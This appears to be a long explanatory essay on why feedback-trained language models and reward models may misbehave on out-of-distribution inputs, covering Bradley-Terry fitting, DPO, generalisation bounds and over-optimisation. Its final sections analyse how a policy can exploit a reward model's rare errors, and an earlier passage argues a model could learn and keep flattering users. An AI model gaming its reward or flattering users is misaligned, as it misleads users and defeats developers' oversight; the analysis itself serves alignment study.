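# Out-of-distribution inputs as a limit on learned reward and preference-based training

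## How feedback training works and what data it sees

Feedback training is any training that adjusts a model towards outputs that people, other models or automatic checks have judged better. Developers of large language models apply it after a first stage of training on text, because a model trained only on text learns to continue documents plausibly, which may not produce helpful answers to questions. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers popularised in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to its language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses,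 reports that RLHF had by then become the primary way of preparing large language models for release.

A system trained on feedback learns from a finite set of judgments, but its users can type anything. Researchers call inputs unlike the training examples "out of distribution" (OOD), a loose term that can be defined precisely in several ways. What feedback training can guarantee about the system's behavior on such inputs depends on how the training uses those judgments.

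### From pairs of answers to a trained chatbot

A chatbot might generate two answers to the prompt "How long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge?" Answer A gives about a week, and answer B gives a month if the eggs smell fine. A paid labeler picks A. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together form one item of preference data. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

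Each record holds little information. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, explains that some interfaces let labelers mark a strong or weak preference on an eight-point scale, but developers then reduce the mark to a win or loss. Lambert adds that the winning answer need only be better than the alternative on the screen, so both may be wrong.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that gives each response a score. Most developers connect scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

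$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at −0.5. The difference is 2, $e^{-2}$ is about 0.135, and the probability that a labeler prefers A comes to 1/1.135, or about 88%. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 4 about 98%. For a sense of scale, two labelers choosing independently at 88% would agree with each other about 79% of the time. OpenAI's labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons overall, so a difference of 2 marks a somewhat clearer case than the usual one.

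Fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on each comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$, which is about 0.13 if the labeler picked A in the example and 2.13 if the labeler picked B. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 99.5 would fit equally well. The comparisons also don't determine how an answer about eggs should score against an answer about tax.

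In the last step the chatbot itself changes. Researchers call it the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference policy})$$

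The reference policy is the model before this step. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. Without the penalty, the reward model's score can keep rising while the quality of the answers falls, which is called over-optimisation.

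The ideal solution to this problem multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. If the reference policy gave A and B equal chances and A's score is 2 higher, the ideal policy makes A about 7 times as likely as B when $\beta = 1$, and nearly 500 million times as likely ($e^{20}$) when $\beta = 0.1$. An error of 2 in a score therefore changes the relative probabilities by the same factors, whether the score is based on a thousand similar comparisons or none.

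### Other sources of judgment

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. They show that if a policy is ideal for some reward, that reward equals $\beta \log(\text{policy}/\text{reference policy})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The loss can then be computed from the recorded pairs and the probabilities that the policy and reference policy assign to those answers. Training raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, most strongly where the current model ranks the pair wrongly, and does not require sampling new answers.

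This makes DPO simpler, but DPO still depends on its data. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when training makes a losing answer less likely, other answers become more likely, possibly including ones that nobody has compared. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which proposes another method of fitting the policy directly, notes that the performance of such methods depends on how far the answers in the dataset are from those of the model being trained. Its experiments therefore treat that distance as a setting to tune, with six variants.

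A second language model can take the labeler's place. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a model to judge responses against a list of principles written by people, and no human labeled any output as harmful. This is cheap and quick. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert dates its wider success to the arrival of GPT-4-class models. The judging model can compare far more pairs than 40 contractors can, but it is also a trained model, so whether its judgments are reliable on unfamiliar pairs remains an open question.

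Automatic checkers, which run unit tests on a program or compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, come closest to avoiding the out-of-distribution problem. They apply a fixed rule, so they have no learned score that could be wrong on an unusual response, although the rule may be a poor proxy for what the developer wanted. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that such checks need questions with an accessible correct answer, and that many of them assess only the end result. They can't grade a letter of condolence, for example. The policy also still trains on a finite set of problems, however its responses are graded.

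### Four distributions

Feedback training involves at least four distributions, although the phrase "the training distribution" suggests only one. A distribution here is the assumed source of a set of examples, with a probability for each possible example. InstructGPT is old, but it is a useful illustration because OpenAI described its data in detail.

| Distribution | In the egg example | In InstructGPT |
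|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the preference data | The egg question and every other question put to labelers | About 33,000 prompts, some from users of OpenAI's trial interface and some from labelers |
| Responses in the preference data | Answers A and B | Samples mostly from models with supervised training only, plus some from policies already under optimisation |
| Responses the policy produces during optimisation | New answers about eggs, which the reward model scores and no labeler has compared | Samples from a changing policy on about 31,000 prompts, all from users |
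| Inputs met in use | Whatever people type | Customers' requests, whose production traffic OpenAI left out of the training data |

Successful training creates the gap between the recorded responses and the policy's own, because optimisation is meant to move the policy away from where it began, and so away from the answers that labelers saw. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that if the new policy produces styles, lengths or formats that were rare in the data, the reward model has to extrapolate from little evidence, and a direct preference objective has the same problem. Developers can narrow this gap by collecting fresh comparisons on the current model's answers. Lambert reports that practitioners regard such "on-policy" data as important, though he calls the need for it poorly documented, and he cites 14 stages of data collection for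 Meta's Llama 2.

Fresh comparisons do much less to close the gap between training prompts and the inputs a model receives in use. Casper and colleagues recommend collecting feedback on a distribution similar to that of deployment, with extra weight on difficult cases, but concede that conversations with users are not guaranteed to match any particular distribution well. OpenAI's data for InstructGPT was over 96% English. The KL penalty doesn't help here, because training computes it on training prompts. Two policies can be equally close to the reference policy on all of those prompts and still respond very differently to a question in Welsh.

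It also matters which model receives the unfamiliar input. A reward model takes both a prompt and a response as input, so an ordinary question with a bizarre answer can be out of distribution for the reward model even though the question is familiar to the policy. An unusual question from a user reaches the policy after release, when the reward model is usually no longer in use. Evidence about one case does not necessarily apply to the other.

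*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines the coverage of feedback data with two ratios, the share of all possible prompts that received feedback and the share of all possible responses to those prompts that did. Both are tiny. A typical vocabulary of 32,000 word-pieces allows about $10^{90}$ different responses of just 20 pieces. But this count exaggerates the difficulty, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish that no policy will produce and no user will type. A more useful measure of coverage is how much probability the training distribution assigns to the prompts and responses that will actually occur.

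### The ordinary guarantee

Statistics does offer a promise about unseen cases. It requires that the training examples be independent draws from one distribution and that the test cases come from the same distribution. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a bound of this type for reward models. In the simplest case, where the policy has not yet moved, it implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$

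$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

The excess loss is how much worse the fitted reward model does, on average, than the best reward model of the same design. $N$ is the number of comparisons, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ (the Rademacher complexity) measures how well models of that design can fit pure noise. With 33,000 independent comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term is about $0.015C$, and four times as many comparisons would halve it. The complexity term is a bigger problem because, for a very large network, it can be large enough to make the bound uninformative.

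In practice, developers set some comparisons aside and test the reward model on those. An accuracy of 72% on 2,000 fresh pairs has a standard error of about one percentage point, regardless of the network's size. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.4% accuracy for labelers whose judgments were in the training data and 69.6% for groups of labelers whose judgments were left out. This result is encouraging about a change of labelers, but it does not test a change in the prompts or responses.

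Even when its condition holds, the guarantee applies only to an average. If one prompt in 10,000 is about some rare subject, a reward model can get every comparison on that subject wrong and lose only 0.01 percentage points of overall accuracy.

Optimisation changes the policy, so its responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on. Ackermann and colleagues compare the best reward model for the original policy's responses with the best one for the current policy's responses. On the current policy's responses, the first model can never do better than the second, and they expect the two to be the same only at the first training step. The two can differ even with unlimited comparisons, so they conclude that more data may not be enough for standard RLHF to reach the best policy.

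Their argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgments exactly. If some setting did, and the Bradley-Terry formula held, unlimited data would identify it, because a language model gives every response some probability above zero and an infinite sample would include them all. Real samples are finite, so this exception is theoretical. The argument removes a guarantee, but it does not prove that a reward model fails whenever the policy changes. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats the mismatch as a quantity in its own bound, which developers can shrink by collecting comparisons of responses closer to the policy's own.

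### What "unstable" can mean

Engineers often call a training run "unstable" when the optimisation itself goes wrong, and Ouyang and colleagues use the word this way about their largest reward models. When the concern is unfamiliar inputs, "unstable" describes the finished model and has three senses.

**Different results from repeated training.** Suppose a developer trains two chatbots on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting point or the order of the data. The chatbots might answer the egg question alike but differ on a question far from anything the labelers saw. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that many reward functions can fit the same feedback perfectly. Experiments are needed to show whether repeated runs actually learn different ones, because a learning algorithm does not pick among them at random.

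A single trained model is sensitive to small changes of input if its answer flips when a user writes "refrigerator" instead of "fridge" or adds a blank line. Retraining would not reveal this fault, since every run might be equally sensitive.

A reward model scores any text, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts a score difference of 2 into an 88% preference probability even when no comparison in the training data is relevant. The policy also answers fluently on subjects that no labeler judged. Casper and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF can sound confident while wrong, and that this can raise their ratings.

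Unsupported confidence is a different fault from instability. A chatbot could be stable and still confidently give the same wrong answer in every training run and under every rewording of the question. Two runs could also produce different answers, each expressed with suitable doubt. Finding one fault in an experiment therefore doesn't establish the other.

### The two claims

One claim is that a system trained on feedback must behave unstably on out-of-distribution inputs. The other is that "out of distribution" has no operational definition for a given learning algorithm, meaning that no procedure takes the algorithm, its training data and a new input and determines whether the input is out of distribution.

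A record of failures, however long, shows only that systems trained on feedback can be unstable on unfamiliar inputs, not that they must be. A single well-described case of stable behaviour on such inputs would count against the stronger claim. InstructGPT is a modest candidate. Ouyang and colleagues found that it could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. But their tests were informal, and following instructions only sometimes hardly counts as stable behaviour.

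The two claims are also hard to defend together, because if nobody can determine which inputs are out of distribution, nobody can test whether systems must be unstable on them. Counting an input as out of distribution whenever the model misbehaves on it would make the instability claim true by definition. A usable definition would have to classify inputs before anyone looked at the model's answers.

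## What a finite set of judgments leaves undetermined

Many rules fit the same finite set of judgments and disagree elsewhere. The case for unavoidable instability usually starts from this fact rather than from a record of failures. The argument is that the judgments don't determine which of these rules is learned, so behaviour elsewhere is arbitrary. That conclusion is doubtful, because a learning algorithm always ends up with one rule, and it may end up with the same one, or a good one, every time.

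### A region that the sample misses

Suppose a developer draws a million examples at random, and that one kind of input, say questions about a particular rare drug interaction, has a probability of 1 in 100 million. The chance that the sample includes even one is

$$1-(1-10^{-8})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-0.01} \approx 0.00995$$

or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, two reward models that agree everywhere else and give opposite scores in this region have exactly the same training error. Even if the sample catches one such question, getting it wrong raises the training error by one millionth. A test set of the same size has the same weakness. For a 95% chance of seeing the region once, the developer would need about 300 million examples.

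Total failure in so rare a region adds at most one part in 100 million to the average error, but a service with 100 million requests a day would receive about one request from it daily. Rare regions can also add up. If 10 million of them together make up 10% of all requests, a million training examples will fall in only about 1% of them, and nearly 10% of requests will come from regions with no training example.

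Held-out testing measures performance on this long tail better than the argument suggests. About a tenth of the test examples will also come from the tail, nearly all of them from regions that training missed, so the test error reflects the model's average performance on unseen regions, though not its performance on any particular one. The average is also reliable only while the probability of each region stays the same. If people begin asking the drug question 1% of the time, its weight in the average error grows a million-fold. Optimisation against a reward model can cause a similar shift.

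### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned the worry about unseen inputs into a theorem about every learning algorithm. The setting is a finite or countable set of possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1. For preference data, an input would be a prompt with two answers, and the label would record which answer wins. A target gives each input $x$ a probability $p_x$ that its label is 1. In the precise form given by Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, every algorithm $A$, on every distribution of inputs, satisfies

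$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim U}\;\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[L_{\text{off}}(A(S))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $S$ is the training sample, $A(S)$ is the rule the algorithm learns from it, and $L_{\text{off}}$ is the probability that this rule mislabels an input drawn from outside $S$. $U$ is an average over all possible targets, with each $p_x$ drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1.

The result follows because, under $U$, the label of an unseen input is independent of every label in the sample and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so any guess is right with probability 1/2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes-or-no features and therefore come in eight kinds. After someone has tasted six kinds, there are still four possible pairs of labels for the other two. Whatever this person predicts, both predictions are right in one of the four cases, exactly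 one is right in two cases, and neither is right in the last. The average error is therefore 1/2, whether the person reasons carefully from the sample or guesses at random.

The theorem's conclusion depends on $U$. An average that makes unseen labels independent of seen ones already assumes that nothing can be learned, as critics pointed out soon after the theorem appeared. This assumption bears little resemblance to real preferences. If labelers prefer answer A to B 88% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, each reward difference under the Bradley-Terry formula is about 2, so the model predicts that A will beat C about 98% of the time, although nobody has compared them. Under the uniform average, the prediction for A against C would stay at 50%, which almost nobody would believe about three answers on keeping eggs.

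In reply, Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that he advocated a uniform distribution, which he calls a tool for proving other results. He argues that real targets may well be distributed non-uniformly, but that this alone doesn't support any particular algorithm, since the distribution could just as easily favor a rival. Averaging over all distributions of targets, instead of over the targets themselves, makes the algorithms equal again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this repeats the unsupported assumption of uniformity at the level of distributions, and that Wolpert needs to justify it. They seem to be right, but part of his point still holds. A developer who trusts a reward model on inputs unlike its training data assumes that the algorithm's inductive bias suits human preferences, which the training data alone can't establish.

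A weaker version of the theorem doesn't rely on an average over learning problems. For any fixed procedure from data to conclusions, there is some learning problem on which it does badly while another procedure does well. In one textbook version, if the sample covers no more than half of the possible inputs, there is a target on which the fixed procedure has an expected error of at least a quarter and another procedure makes no errors. So every learner needs an inductive bias, but it doesn't follow that a given learner has the wrong bias for its target.

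The theorem also concerns accuracy, not stability. An algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs 0 is as stable as a learner can be, and it still satisfies the equation above, with an average error of 1/2.

The theorem is also consistent with the ordinary statistical guarantee. Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive that if an algorithm picks whichever of $M$ candidate rules makes the fewest errors on $n$ training examples, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best candidate by at most $\sqrt{\ln M/(2n)}$. For a million candidates and 33,000 comparisons, the gap is about 1.4 percentage points. The two results are compatible even when the set of possible inputs is so large that new inputs almost never repeat training inputs, because under the uniform average even the best candidate is barely better than a coin flip. The guarantee only limits how much worse the chosen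 rule is than the best candidate, which may itself be useless. This is why Wolpert could show that low training error, a simple class of rules and a large sample do not together ensure low error off the training set.

### When the distribution changes

With some knowledge of the new distribution, a developer can say more. Shai Ben-David and co-authors published the standard bound for this situation in 2010. For a rule $h$ from a class $H$, trained on a source distribution and used on a target distribution,

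$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{source}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda$$

| Term | Meaning | What a developer needs to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon_{\text{source}}(h)$ | Error on the training distribution | Held-out labeled examples |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}$ | The largest difference between the two distributions in how often any two rules in $H$ disagree | Unlabeled inputs from both distributions |
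| $\lambda$ | The smallest total error, source plus target, that any single rule in $H$ can achieve | Labels from both distributions |

No quantity of unlabeled inputs is enough to estimate the last term, $\lambda$. Suppose the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, but every human judgment has reversed. The distance is then 0, but $\lambda$ is 1, because any rule that is right on the old judgments is wrong on the new ones. In a less extreme case, labelers might reward confident answers on familiar subjects, where such answers are usually right, and the same preference might be wrong for medical questions, which people could discover only by judging medical answers.

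The bound is also loose. OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT disagreed with labelers on about 28% of comparisons. Labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so if all comparisons were equally hard, even a perfect rule would disagree with a labeler about 16% of the time. With the same noise on both distributions, $\lambda$ would be at least 0.33. The first and last terms would then add up to about 0.60, even without the distance term. Random guessing has an error of 0.50, so a bound this high allows for failure but does not predict it.

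### Gaps on the training prompts themselves

Even unlimited comparisons on familiar prompts leave something open. Take any reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and add an arbitrary function of the prompt alone:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

The offset $c(x)$ cancels from the difference between any two answers to the same prompt, as in the derivation of DPO, so $r$ and $r'$ predict the same probability for every comparison a labeler could make. The offset also does no harm in ordinary RLHF, because it disappears when the ideal policy's probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. It would matter if a developer used the raw score to block every answer below zero. An offset of −10 on medical prompts could then block nearly all medical answers without changing how well the reward fits the comparisons.

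*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what comparisons leave undetermined when an agent acts in steps. Each step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ earns a reward, and later rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Labelers compare whole sequences of steps, called trajectories. Suppose we add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory, each added $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels against the next step's $-\Phi(s')$ after discounting, so in the end only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If $\Phi$ has the same value at every starting state, every trajectory's total shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes.

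Researchers call this change potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that infinitely many comparisons of complete trajectories, with choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model, determine the reward except for potential shaping and arbitrary changes on steps the agent can never reach. The chatbot's prompt offset is closely related. Labelers compare only answers to the same prompt, so $\Phi$ can also differ between starting states.

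Labelers who sometimes make mistakes supply more information about the size of reward differences than labelers who never do. If A always beats B, the difference in reward could be 2 or 200, but if A wins 88% of the time and the formula holds, the difference is 2. Without this noise, a developer could double every reward and still fit the data, even though doubling the rewards affects the ideal policy exactly as halving $\beta$ does. This advantage relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data, as Skalse and colleagues caution, and real labelers provide neither.

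Much of the ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because the different rewards that fit the data often lead to the same best policy. The ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. If the agent can now reach states it could not reach in training, the data do not constrain the rewards there, so the learned reward in those states depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias.

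When an agent learns from demonstrations, a much smaller change can be enough. Suppose a commuter always takes a taxi that is equally likely to arrive early or late. Rewards of 1 for early and 1 for late fit this choice as well as rewards of 2 and 0, since both average 1. In a city where taxis arrive early 90% of the time, the averages become 1 and 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever an action's consequences change, for any average value there is a reward that fits the old demonstrations and gives the action that value. The proof requires rewards that can depend on a step's outcome. It also doesn't apply to comparisons of individual trajectories, which would distinguish the two taxi rewards.

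Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives a simpler example of missing information. A robot learns to make coffee on a surface that only ever holds mugs and ingredients, and later finds a vase there. If the robot has learned only from making coffee, its training data is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. A robot built on a language model has also trained on a lot of text in which people mind when vases break. What it learned from that text might settle the question, even though the coffee feedback doesn't.

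### How networks fill the gap

Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain why it is hard to say what bias a neural network has. A large network can represent almost any continuous function, so its design rules out very little. Many settings of its weights, possibly billions, fit the training data perfectly. The training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, makes repeated small adjustments to reduce the error. This process introduces a bias that no engineer specified, because it tends to arrive at solutions that are simple in some technical sense, such as having small weights or changing little when the weights are perturbed.

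For some simple networks, researchers can describe how predictions behave far from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input through unchanged when it is positive. A network of such units computes a function made of a finite number of flat pieces, so a straight path from the origin eventually stays within one piece. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that the predictions of trained two-layer networks, under idealised conditions (infinite width and infinitely small training steps), approach a straight line along any direction from the origin, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In their experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

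If the true function curves, the predictions go wrong. A network that has learned $x^2$ between −1 and 1, and continues at the slope it had at the edge, would predict 19 at $x = 10$, where the right answer is 100. Xu and colleagues found that networks failed in this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, the networks did extrapolate a sum of absolute values, which follows a straight line in every direction from the origin. Anyone who knew the theorem could have predicted the general shape of these large failures.

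A classifier's confidence can also grow along the same straight lines. The classifier turns scores into probabilities with a generalised version of the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the difference between two scores grows from zero by 0.5 for each unit of distance, confidence rises from 88% at a distance of 4 to 99.995% at a distance of 20, even with no training examples nearby. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that under a mild condition on the network's weights, confidence in some class approaches 100% as distance grows in almost every direction.

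Hein and colleagues' theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, and a language model's input consists of word-pieces from a fixed list, so the result doesn't apply directly to a chatbot or its reward model. They also prove that a different design, the radial basis function network, has the opposite behavior. Its scores fade with distance from the training examples, so its confidence approaches an even split between the classes. Both designs learn from finite data, so finite data can't be the whole explanation for unsupported confidence.

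### A learner that extrapolates perfectly

A system trained on feedback can remain stable on unfamiliar inputs, as a linear learner shows. Suppose labelers' true reward is 2 points for each correct fact in an answer minus 1 point for each error, and the reward model is also a weighted sum of facts and errors. When two answers differ by one fact, labelers prefer the one with more facts 88% of the time, which gives a weight of 2. When they differ by one error, labelers prefer the one with fewer errors 73% of the time, which gives a weight of −1. These two choice rates fully determine the model, so it will correctly score an answer with 500 facts and 40 errors 960 points above an empty one, even if no training answer had more than three facts.

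The example assumes that the developer knows the choice rates exactly. With finitely many labelers, the weights are slightly off, and the resulting error in the score grows with distance. An error of 0.01 in the weight for facts changes the score by 5 points at 500 facts. More comparisons reduce the error in the weights, and the score does not become erratic at any distance.

Xu and colleagues prove that a more flexible learner, a two-layer ReLU network, can also learn a linear target exactly, at every distance, under the same idealised conditions. It can do so from $2d$ well-chosen examples, where $d$ is the number of input features. The examples must include a set of perpendicular directions and their opposites, so two features require four examples. Enough random examples also work if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. In experiments, errors were much larger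 when one feature was constant in the training data or some features took values of only one sign. Xu and colleagues compare such restricted data to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

Missing data can leave a weight undetermined without making training runs disagree. A third feature in the linear reward model could equal 1 for answers in Welsh and 0 otherwise. If no training answer is in Welsh, the Welsh weight never moves from its starting value, because gradient descent adjusts a weight only when its feature is non-zero in the data. If the developer starts all weights at zero, every run ends with a Welsh weight of zero, and the model treats Welsh the same way each time. If the developer starts from random weights, each run keeps its own random Welsh weight, and two runs can rank the same English and Welsh answers in opposite orders. A small penalty on large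 weights would pull the Welsh weight towards zero and remove most of the difference between runs.

The comparisons are identical in all of these cases and leave the Welsh weight equally undetermined. Instability appears only when the algorithm sets that weight by chance. The argument from finite feedback therefore proves that there is no guarantee, but not that there is instability. To prove instability, its defenders also need the premise that the algorithms developers use leave such questions to chance or to trivial details of the input. That premise may be true of large networks, but only experiments, such as training the same system repeatedly, can show it.

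The counterexample also depends on the learner's form matching the target's, which the data can't confirm. If labelers got tired of facts after the first fifty, the same comparisons would produce the same model, and its score of 960 would be badly wrong even though it was the same in every run.

### Whether the bias favours intended values

If inductive bias decides how a model behaves beyond the feedback, developers would want to know which behaviour it favours. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that alignment (behaving as people intend) generalises further than capabilities do. Part of his case is that judging is easier than doing. Most people can recognise a good meal or a cruel remark more reliably than they can cook or write well, so a model should be able to learn what people value from less data than it needs to learn how to achieve it. He also argues that human text is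 full of human values, so a model that learns to predict it well in the first stage of training must already represent those values, and feedback is then needed only to connect them to behaviour. On this view, the robot with the vase has a good chance of learning the rule "don't break people's things", because the model already represents that rule and it is simpler than a special rule for kitchens.

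Opponents reply that a bias towards simple rules helps capabilities more than it helps values. Almost any training task, even a badly designed one, rewards competence, because a model that reasons better usually scores better. Training doesn't reward good values as consistently. If labelers slightly favour flattery, the rule that best fits their choices includes some flattery, and an honest model would score worse. Opponents also argue that capable systems tend to correct their mistakes about the world but not their values. A model with a faulty habit in arithmetic will find that its programs fail, and can trace the fault. A model that values flattery meets no comparable failure, and any decision to change would depend on the values it already has.

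The two sides are partly answering different questions. Millidge's case is strongest on whether a model can represent what people want, and opponents can accept that without accepting that feedback makes the model act on it. The opponents' flattery example is mainly about an error already present in the training judgments, not about unfamiliar inputs, and more judgments of the same kind would only reinforce it. Millidge's argument about judging seems weaker where labelers judge badly, such as on long technical answers they can't check.

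Neither argument specifically predicts that behaviour on unfamiliar inputs will be unstable. If Millidge is right, it should often be stable and roughly what people intended. If his opponents are right about flattery, a chatbot could flatter users as consistently in Welsh as in English, in every training run, and on subjects no labeler saw.

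## Theory of optimising a reward model beyond its data

When an answer is unlike any in the training data, the reward model's score for it depends on the model's inductive bias. How much that score matters depends on optimisation. If the reward model overrates a kind of answer that the policy almost never produces, the error is almost harmless at first. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely whether they are good or merely overrated, so overrated answers become more common as training goes on.

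Something similar happens when an employer interviews 500 people and hires the one with the best score. If skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in scores, about half of the winner's lead over the average applicant is luck. Interviewing more people raises the top score, and the amount of the lead that comes from luck grows too.

### How far an error can grow

For a single prompt, let $e(y)$ be the size of the reward model's error on answer $y$, $\mu(y)$ the probability of that answer in the training distribution, and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the policy. The policy's expected error is

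$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]=\sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y)=\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,\mu(y)\,e(y)\;\le\;\max_y\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\;\times\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[e]$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $\mu(y)$, and the last step replaces every ratio with the largest one. If the average error on the training distribution is 0.1 and the policy makes no answer more than 3 times as likely, the average error under the policy is at most 0.3. The bound holds for any reward model and any training method.

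The ratio can be too large for the bound to be useful. If the policy produces an answer that had no chance of appearing in the training data, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no information. A language model gives every answer some probability, which keeps the ratio finite, but it can still be very large because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A policy that makes each of 200 tokens 10% more likely makes the whole answer about 190 million times as likely. The ratio also depends on the prompts, so it can rise when a subject becomes more common in use, even if the policy hasn't changed.

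A single freak answer can set the maximum, so theorists often use an average instead. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage by $C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi(y)/\mu(y)]$, the average ratio over the policy's own answers. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\;\le\;\sqrt{C^\pi\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]}$$

Best-of-$N$ sampling is a simple alternative to reinforcement learning in which the developer draws $N$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the reward model was trained on the reference policy's answers, its expected error on the chosen answer is therefore at most $\sqrt{N}$ times its root-mean-square error in training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases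 where the reward lost is at least about $0.17\sqrt{N}$ times that training error, so in the worst case the loss does grow with $\sqrt{N}$.

### A rare error that takes over the policy

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can move much further than best-of-$N$, because its ideal policy weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a region of strange answers holds one millionth of the reference policy's probability. These answers deserve a score of 0, like everything else, but the reward model gives them 20. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 1, the region's share of the optimised policy is

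$$\frac{10^{-6}\times e^{20}}{10^{-6}\times e^{20}+(1-10^{-6})\times e^{0}}\approx\frac{485.2}{486.2}\approx 99.8\%$$

Before optimisation, the region added 20 × 0.000001 = 0.00002 to the reward model's average error, and a dataset of 33,000 comparisons would probably include no examples from it. After optimisation, the average error is about 19.96. The ratio bound gives the same figure (998,000 × 0.00002), so the bound is exact here.

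The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it grows only with the logarithm of the region's rarity. Moving nearly all of the policy's probability into a one-in-a-million region produces a KL divergence of about $\ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8$ nats. At $\beta=1$, the resulting penalty of 13.8 is smaller than the false reward of 20. In general, when everything else scores zero, a region of probability $q$ overrated by $\Delta$ receives more than half of the policy's probability once $\Delta/\beta$ exceeds roughly $\ln(1/q)$. The region's share changes abruptly around this threshold, and at $\beta=2$ it would be only 2.2%.

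This outcome also depends on no other answers scoring well. If 1% of the reference policy's answers truly deserved a score of 12, the strange answers' share would fall to about 23%. That would still be bad, but most of the answers would be good.

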